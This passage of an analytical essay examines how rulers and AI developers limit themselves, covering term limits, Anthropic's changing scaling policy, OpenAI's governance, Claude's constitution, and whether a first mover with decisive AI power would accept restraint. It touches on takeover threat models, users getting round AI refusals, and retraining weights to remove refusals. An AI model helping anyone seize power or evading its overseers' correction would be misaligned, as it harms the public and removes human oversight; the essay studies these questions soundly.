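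President Hosni Mubarak kept the court but changed its leadership. By custom its most senior judge became chief justice, but the law let the president choose. In 2001 Mubarak appointed Fathi Naguib, a senior judge from outside the court who had worked in the justice ministry, and the court soon gained several new members. It caused the government far less trouble afterwards. In 2007 Mubarak had the constitution amended to reduce the judges' role in elections.

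The judges had been cautious long before this. They never stopped the government from trying civilians in military courts, which it used against its most serious opponents. That restraint probably helped the court survive for two decades, but it also left in prison many of the people who might have defended the court.

Investors had little reason to object in 2001, because they wanted protection from having their property seized, and Mubarak could offer them that while weakening the court's control over elections. A ruler who creates an independent body to win someone's cooperation can later remove the powers that person doesn't need.

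### Why some limits held

Presidents succeeded in two thirds of their attempts to evade term limits in Versteeg and colleagues' survey, even when the breach was visible. Visibility helped protect the limits where people who did not depend on the president were ready to act. In Burkina Faso, President Blaise Compaoré tried to amend the constitution in 2014 after 27 years in power. Crowds burned the parliament building on the day of the vote, and he fled the country the next day. Grothe and Vaughan report that power brokers in Indonesian President Joko Widodo's own coalition blocked a third term. Party leaders who hope to become president have a strong motive to enforce a term limit, and they have their own voters and organisations.

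The same point helps to explain why a court could stop a president in Colombia but not in Niger. In 2010 the Colombian court struck down a planned referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, partly because he would have gained too much control over appointments. Uribe obeyed, although he was very popular. His allies could expect to keep power without him, and his former defence minister won the election. In Niger, the constitutional court ruled against the president's planned referendum in 2009, but he dissolved the court and held the vote anyway. The army overthrew him the following year.

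Niger also shows that an enforcer strong enough to remove a leader may not restore the rule. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies found no sign that the officers behind recent African coups meant to give up power. Civilians with separate sources of support are safer enforcers, particularly when they need one another. In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to delay the February 2024 election. The Constitutional Council ruled against him, civil society groups protested, and the vote took place in March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Africa's 'Leaders for Life'* also credits pressure from regional blocs in such cases. The National Democratic Institute's *Holding the Line* describes domestic groups as decisive and says that well-timed foreign support makes them more effective.

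Rulers also accepted limits more readily when they still needed something others could withhold. The KMT needed American support and, after 1991, votes. Xi commanded the army and the party, and the legislators who voted on his term depended on the party for their positions. Mubarak still needed investors, but they had no stake in the limit he wanted to remove. In Mexico, Morena needed almost no votes from outside its coalition to remake the courts.

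Some signs of an enforcer's strength are visible before any conflict, which matters because it is easy to call an enforcer strong after it has won. These signs include whether the ruler appoints the enforcers, whether he can dismiss them or add to their number, and whether they have money, voters or troops that he does not control. By that standard, Egypt's court was vulnerable from the day it opened, since the president could always choose its chief justice. An enforcer's strength can also change while the written rule stays the same. China's two-term limit had the same wording in 2017 as in 1982, but the elders and rival officials who had once given it force were dead, retired or in prison.

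## What AI developers have promised and what became of it

China's two-term limit lasted only while people outside the president's control could defend it. An AI developer's promise is often even weaker, because the company itself judges whether it has kept the promise and can change the wording. Some developers have gone further and given outsiders power over their boards. As with a king's promise, it matters whom each of these limits binds, who can enforce it, and who can release the company from it.

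### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies meant them to last only until regulations covered the same subjects.

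In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that scored zero kept its promise, because it may have had good security but withheld the details to keep them from thieves.

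### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a more demanding promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

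The promise always had an exception, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces through the early versions of the policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate.

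The policy changed what the company did. According to Anthropic (2026), it developed better filters for blocking dangerous requests to meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It brought the standard into force in May 2025, but that month it also narrowed the security requirements, which no longer covered theft by technically sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to get round the filters. Even if that was right, the company made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

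### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. Its main reason was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

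The company gave three further reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, and those results did not prove that the models could help anyone build a weapon. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules. Finally, some of the safeguards the company might need later were beyond what any company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

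Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is a serious problem with any limit when the party it binds decides whether it applies. But it is a better argument for letting someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold than for removing the consequence of crossing it.

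Semafor reported that a board member, whom it did not name, had described the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The remark probably comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and wrote on the day of its release about the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Karnofsky advised on the policy as an employee and did not sit on the board. He thought people had been wrong to believe the policy bound Anthropic as the ropes bound Elster's Ulysses, since the company had always been free to revise it, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

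Critics objected that people had relied on that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning, because a company does not give up sales lightly. A report that admits high risk will alarm people less than a pause would if the company releases the model anyway. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

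Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Their view is reasonable, but it means that the promise had little value as a limit. Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to choose between pausing and using the exception. The board could approve the change after consulting a body of trustees, so the company did not need anyone else's consent. By contrast, the members of Parliament who extended their own terms in 1716 needed the Lords and the king to agree.

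### What replaced it

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It turned most of the stronger measures it had planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added four new commitments.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Safety roadmap | Publish goals and grade its own progress towards them | Anthropic |
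| Risk reports | Publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months | Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| External review | Show outsiders a nearly complete report if a model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out important information | The reviewers, who can publish criticism but cannot stop a release |
| Commitments tied to competitors | Delay its models in certain situations, described below | Anthropic |

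The roadmap's goals are specific enough for outsiders to track, though they are not binding. For instance, Anthropic aimed by January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, though the company itself had set the goal, chosen the comparison and graded the result.

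The commitments tied to competitors matter most for a company that might become a first mover. Anthropic has promised to delay development and release if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It has also promised to delay if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The first commitment would restrict the company when competition did not force it to hurry. But it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic alone decides whether it does.

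One rule does give outsiders a veto. The board and the trustees must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to release a risky model relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the danger. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it themselves.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it made clear that it could still choose to pause when no rule required it to. Later that month it strengthened the outside check by letting the trustees demand an external review and veto the choice of reviewers. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reduced the number of employees promised the complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

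Anthropic also twice redefined "highly capable", the term that triggers both external review and the promise to delay while in the lead. Under the July definition, a model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the overall rate of AI progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, progress would continue at the old rate and the second condition would not apply, however much the company depended on AI. Anthropic chose this condition to detect progress that feeds on itself, but as long as it can redefine the term, it can also postpone both obligations.

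### Trustees, charities and shareholders

A company can also limit itself by giving someone else power over its board. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that its policy mentions. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and the company designed that number to grow into a majority. The trustees can therefore replace people who run the company, whereas a safety report can only criticise them.

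However, Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong. The supermajority requirement makes the Trust harder to remove than a policy the board can rewrite, but shareholders, who profit from the company's growth, still have the final decision.

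OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values and cared about safety, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this promise, and the company could always judge that a rival did not share its values. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, yet OpenAI was still competing with it. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the conditions are so loose that it is hard to say when they apply.

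In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company to attract investors and limited how much they could earn. The non-profit's board controlled the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. The limit would cost investors money only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which made it easy to accept in 2019 and much more expensive later.

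In November 2023, the non-profit's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Like the captains in Myerson's court, the directors had the legal right to remove a leader, but the people whose cooperation they needed sided with Altman.

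In October 2025 OpenAI removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce the duties of charities. The attorneys general also secured safety conditions, including a committee of the non-profit that can stop a release.

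The attorneys general succeeded in keeping outside control over OpenAI's board because OpenAI did not appoint them and could not dismiss them. Their power came from charity law, which applied because the founders had chosen to make OpenAI a non-profit. But they did not preserve the profit cap, which would have sent OpenAI's largest profits to the public. The investors who had accepted the cap in 2019 now stood to gain from its removal.

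### Instructions to refuse the company itself

A leader who wants to seize power has usually needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, as James II's officers did. AI could do much of their work. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave and that it uses to train them. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

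If the training works, a few people inside the company could not simply order the model to help them. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the models, so it could change the text or train another model without the rule. Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution not to resist correction or retraining by the company's legitimate decision-makers, because a model may have learned bad values by mistake. So Claude may refuse an order but should not stop the company from replacing it with a model that would obey. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-use models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully follow it.

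The rule would be stronger if someone else could see how the company trains its models. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to keep central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, including training that departs from the constitution. It also recommends that every leading developer have controls that even its chief executive could not bypass once AI can automate research. But it lists these controls among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot guarantee to follow alone.

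### Why companies want their competitors to be bound too

A company might refuse to limit itself but welcome a law that limits everyone. Suppose two companies each earn 100 if both develop AI as fast as they can. If only one slows down, it earns 40 and its rival earns 150. If both slow down, each earns 90. Each company also values the lower risk of a disaster at 10 if one slows down and 30 if both do. A company that slows down alone therefore gets 50 in total, less than the 100 it gets if neither slows down, but each gets 120 if a law slows both.

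| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 100 | 160 |
| Company slows down | 50 | 120 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but each would get 120 if both slowed down and only 100 if both raced. They need a rule that someone can enforce against both of them, because either could gain 40 by promising to slow down and secretly continuing to race.

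This argument for a common rule has two weaknesses. A rival that did not care about the risk would get 90 from a joint slowdown and 100 from racing, so it would never voluntarily agree to slow down. And a company in the lead may have selfish reasons to want a slowdown. If the rule protected its market position well enough to give it 110 instead of 90, the company would support the rule even if it cared nothing about safety.

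In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a common slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that AI was speeding up its own development and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and governments would seek an international agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the plan.

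Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, while a company can ignore evaluators it has invited in. Evaluators with good access could still make a broken promise harder to hide.

Antitrust law makes the second step difficult. Competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell, because customers would then pay more for less, and an agreement to release AI models more slowly could have the same effect. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public statements in favour of a slowdown. Companies can lawfully support the same policy if each decides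 for itself, so the subscribers would need to show an agreement.

The suit may discourage companies from cooperating even if it fails. The German towns enforced their boycott of Bruges by punishing merchants who broke it, and AI companies that tried to discipline one another in this way would risk breaking the law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

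On 30 November, Amodei proposed such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with compulsory evaluators and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. He also described steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve safeguards and had restricted its own employees' use of it. It would also try waiting two weeks before using a new model to help train later ones. Amodei hoped other developers would follow, but he preferred a law that let a federal body decide when training should pause.

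The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm from a six-week wait. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts the company. Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with the safeguards, but no outsider can require him to.

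## Why an AI first mover might limit itself, and when the reasons run out

Anthropic delayed its model while it had close competitors and still needed customers, staff and a good reputation. A first mover with a decisive strategic advantage might need none of these, but it could still have reasons to accept limits before gaining that advantage. Rivals might attack it before its lead was secure, and it would need other people's help to build the AI. Its leaders might fear what a successor would do with the same power, or doubt their own judgment. They might also give up very little by sharing. Several of these reasons weaken or disappear once the lead is secure, especially if AI can by then replace soldiers and workers and generate the revenue that governments now raise from taxes.

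### Rivals who might attack first

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the fear that a country's lead in AI can cause among its rivals. China or Russia might attack the United States, even at some risk of nuclear war, if it believed that the United States would soon have AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival as independent states. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it might still attack. The United States might therefore be safer if it could convince others that it would not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and recommend that the United States consider it for its own benefit.

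Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might hope to end the American lead without all-out nuclear war, through a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories. Both sides would then have reason to keep the war small, which could make such an attack more tempting.

The rival's decision depends on three numbers. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the leader will dominate it, *L* its loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of a war. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds off if

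*pL* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c*/*L*.

If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 20 by going to war, it holds off from war as long as it thinks the chance of domination is 20 per cent or less.

The leader therefore doesn't have to remove all of its rival's doubts. The rival may be unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the Americans would use it to dominate others. Suppose it puts these chances at 60, 50 and 80 per cent. The chance of domination is then 24 per cent, which is high enough for the rival to attack. If American promises lower the last figure to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 18 per cent and the rival holds off, although it still thinks the Americans would probably abuse the advantage if they had it.

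This kind of reassurance weakens as AI improves. If the rival later puts each of the first two chances at 90 per cent, it would estimate its chance of being dominated at 49 per cent, even with the same promises. The leader would then have to convince the rival that the chance of abuse was below 25 per cent.

A leader can also reassure a rival by reducing how much the rival would lose by coming second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the country that comes second still benefits from adopting the winner's technology. A rival that expected to lose 15 units by coming second would not start a war in which it expected to lose 20, even if it was sure to lose the race.

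Patell and Guest's model assumes that a war would stop the leader. If an attack might fail, the rival must be more afraid to justify one. If *s* is the chance that an attack succeeds, the rival attacks only if *p* is above *c*/(*sL*).

| Chance that an attack would stop the leader | Estimated chance of domination above which the rival attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
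| 20% or less | It never attacks |

Fear of attack gives a leader a strong reason for restraint while it is ahead but vulnerable. That reason disappears once the leader can protect its data centres well enough that it no longer has to reassure anyone. A leader that wants to dominate others also has a reason to spend its money on defences instead of reassurance.

### Promises that have to outlast the danger

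The power shift problem is that a promise made to prevent an attack has to hold after the danger of attack has passed. Penalties that look large today may mean little to a country that AI has made many times richer and much harder to punish. Patell and Guest add a "type shift problem", which is that the leader's intentions may change. New officials may be more aggressive than those who made the promise, and the same officials may want more once they can get it. In the example, a rival that completely trusted today's American government would still attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of such a change.

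Governments often try to prove their intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of these costly signals by when the leader takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it prevent domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would lose its reputation by breaking | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
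| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow published rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of running a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party returns to it | Only if the payment is at least as large as the gain |

The model has two kinds of leader. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains *V*. The rival can't tell which it faces. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it. A leader that ties its hands incurs a penalty *m* if it breaks its promise. For an aggressive leader, breaking the promise is worth *V* − *m* and keeping it is worth 0, so it keeps the promise only if *m*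 is at least *V*.

Suppose *V* is 100. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader gains 70 by making the promise, waiting until it is strong enough, and then breaking it. If the penalty is 120, the leader would lose 20 by breaking the promise, so it keeps the promise. Both kinds of leader would make the promise with the larger penalty, since it prevents a war that would leave either of them 20 worse off. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it is dealing with.

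Sunk costs fail because they don't change the leader's later choice. An aggressive leader that spends 30 now to show good faith will end up with 70 if it dominates its rival and −30 if it doesn't, so it still gains 100 by dominating.

An aggressive leader has a stronger incentive to accept such a cost than a restrained one. A restrained leader will accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive leader will accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100. Any cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained one first. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

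It is hard to see who could impose a penalty of 120. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that dominated them might not need their cooperation. If those governments could impose a penalty of 120 today but only 30 once the leader had its advantage, the promise would be worth no more than one with a penalty of 30 from the start. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since a government might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that this probably wouldn't be enough to make the promise credible by itself.

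Reducible costs look more promising because the leader hands something over while it is still weak enough to need trust. They don't depend on an angry public or on foreign governments that can still retaliate. But what the leader hands over must be worth at least as much to it as domination, and the leader must be unable to take it back by force.

### Taking the option away

Instead of finding a large enough penalty for domination, a leader could make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A country might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overwhelm others, or AI that has them but refuses to use them for this purpose, even when its own government asks. If this worked, a later government couldn't dominate others even if it wanted to.

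Patell and Guest describe several obstacles:

- **Control.** Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and users often find ways round its rules.
- **Proof.** Rivals would have to be sure that the systems they knew about were safe and also that no secret ones existed. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so an inspection might soon be out of date.
- **Inventions.** AI that refuses to design weapons could still make discoveries that people turn into weapons.
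- **Successors.** AI that refuses to help with domination might help to build a new system that doesn't refuse.

One possible solution to the last problem is to train each system to help build only successors that follow the same rule. But this could make mistakes permanent, because it could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones. Developers need to be able to correct AI that has learned the wrong goals.

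Another option is to restrict the weapons. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about future technologies, proposed "active shields", meaning weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and its owner might try to trigger it with a fake one. A simpler rule may be safer. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a certain country's airspace, which would only require it to track its location. Either way, rivals would have to believe that the country that owned the weapons had few unrestricted ones left and wasn't secretly building more.

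The measures a government could adopt soon are weaker. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert operations. These would mostly cause delay and embarrassment, far less than a penalty of 100. They might still lower a rival's fear from 24 to 18 per cent, but they could also raise it, because the rival may take a new rule about AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are close.

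### Deterrence instead of trust

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no powerful country would stake its survival on a rival's assurances. They expect countries to rely on sabotage instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would threaten to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance.

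They describe the threat as a ladder. A country would begin by spying on a rival's developers, then secretly sabotage the training of their models. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. Large data centres are difficult to hide or defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

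Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishing an attack after it happens, this scheme relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so countries have to know when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully automated AI research as the danger sign, because it might let one country suddenly leave the rest behind. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that nobody can clearly define or monitor such signs, and that sabotage might not stop a project.

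Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's essential services could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair answer about vague lines but a weaker one about monitoring, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while automated research might look like ordinary research from outside.

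Deterrence by sabotage also depends on the leader limiting itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles. In terms of the earlier table, the agreement would keep the chance of a successful attack high, so the leader would still have to take its rivals' fears seriously. But a leader that became able to defend itself would be tempted to abandon the agreement, as the United States abandoned the missile treaty in 2002.

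A threat of sabotage also works better if the threatened country has some trust in its rival. A country has little reason to stop its project under threat if it expects its rival to finish first and dominate it anyway. Deterrence and reassurance therefore work better together than either alone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see deterrence as a way to gain some years in which countries could develop inspections and enforceable agreements.

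### People the first mover still needs

A first mover also depends on its employees, investors, suppliers and allies. Like the captains in Myerson's model, they are most valuable to the leader before it wins, so that is when they can demand limits. But they may not want to, since supporters press for limits only if they fear what the leader will do without those limits. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed, and the company's investors later gained from the removal of the cap on their profits.

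These groups would probably lose their influence at different times. Employees may lose it early, because AI that can do research weakens their threat to resign. Anthropic has promised to delay its models while it is far ahead, but the promise applies only once a model could replace its whole research staff, among other conditions. By then, the staff would be in a poor position to insist that the company keep the promise.

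Investors lose influence when the company can pay for its own growth. Chip suppliers, and the countries that host their factories, may keep theirs longer, because AI that can design a chip still needs a factory to make it. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But chips a company already has will keep working, so suppliers can slow a leader's growth more easily than they can take away its lead.

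Governments depend on far more people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's labour, and that capable AI and robots could end this dependence. A country would no longer need a large population for its output and military strength, so its rulers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast.

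Before the English settlement, Charles I had no standing army to use against Parliament, and James II had one whose officers deserted him. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers and an income from AI would have neither problem. Once AI has replaced a first mover's supporters, the first mover no longer has to limit itself to keep their support. To constrain it after that, the supporters would have to obtain, while they were still needed, a form of control that did not depend on their work, such as a veto over changes to the AI's instructions.

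### Insurance against the next person in charge

Katzke and Futerman point out that AI able to defeat other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. Before anyone knows who will control it, a president, a general and a company's chief executive each have reason to fear the other two. Each might accept limits on everyone as insurance, like the parties that strengthened courts before an election.

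This reason can outlast the danger from abroad. A country with nothing to fear from foreign rivals may still hold elections, and a company with no serious competitors can still replace its chief executive. But the person in control could use AI to watch opponents, influence voters or put down a revolt. If that made him almost certain to stay, insurance against losing power would no longer be worth having.

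Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow will die, and he may worry about what his successor will do. But he could deal with that worry without limiting himself, by writing rules for his successor that take effect after his death.

### Doubt about one's own judgment

A leader might also accept limits because he thinks his values could be mistaken. This reason doesn't depend on rivals or supporters being able to punish him, so it could still hold once his lead is secure. But he may stop doubting himself, especially if nobody around him dares to disagree. Unlike Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens would do to him, he can't learn from anyone's experience of holding this much power. If he takes the danger seriously, he would have to bind himself early and let someone else enforce the limits.

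Self-doubt also affects which limits make sense. Someone who suspects that his principles are wrong shouldn't want AI to enforce them forever, even if they include limits on himself. He would do better with a rule that he could correct only with others' help.

A first mover may also limit itself because it doubts it can control the AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control, because falling behind would seem worse. Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to hurry when they expect the gain from being first to outweigh the risk.

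A leader with no close rival has less to lose by waiting, so a secure lead should make it more careful about this danger. But it can go slowly without giving anyone else a say, and it can speed up again whenever it likes.

### When sharing costs little

If AI made its owners immensely rich, they could share a great deal without noticing much difference. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction rises by the same amount each time his wealth doubles, and AI makes him a hundred times richer, which is about 6.6 doublings. If he gave away a tenth of his new wealth, he would still be about 6.5 doublings ahead. If he gave away half, he would lose only one doubling.

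This argument gets stronger as the leader gets richer, so it still applies once the lead is secure. But it shows only that generosity would cost the leader little, and the leader must still want to be generous. Carvalho thinks elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. He notes that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. But a government with AI police might not fear a revolution.

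Power is also harder than money to share without losing much. A ruler who gives away a tenth of his wealth hardly misses it, but one who gives others a veto may lose the policy he cares about most. Payments also don't limit him if he can stop them at will, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson thought the poor needed votes as well as money. Abundance might still help if he commits early, while others can still insist on a binding rule. A leader who expects to become a hundred times richer may readily accept such a rule if it gives away a tenth of the gains.

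### The American offer of 1946

The United States was the first mover in nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. It did not expect its lead to last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant judged in 1944 that the country would stay ahead for no more than three or four years. They thought only international agreements could protect it from an arms race after that.

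*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plans that followed. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have them all if the system broke down. This would have given each country some protection even if it didn't trust the others.

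Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that his country would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working and countries had agreed on punishments for violations. No country would be able to veto a punishment.

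The order of the steps favoured the Americans. The plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal secret information while the United States gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the plan halfway through and lost little.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The Security Council veto would remain. The United States refused to disarm before it could check that others were keeping the agreement.

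On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

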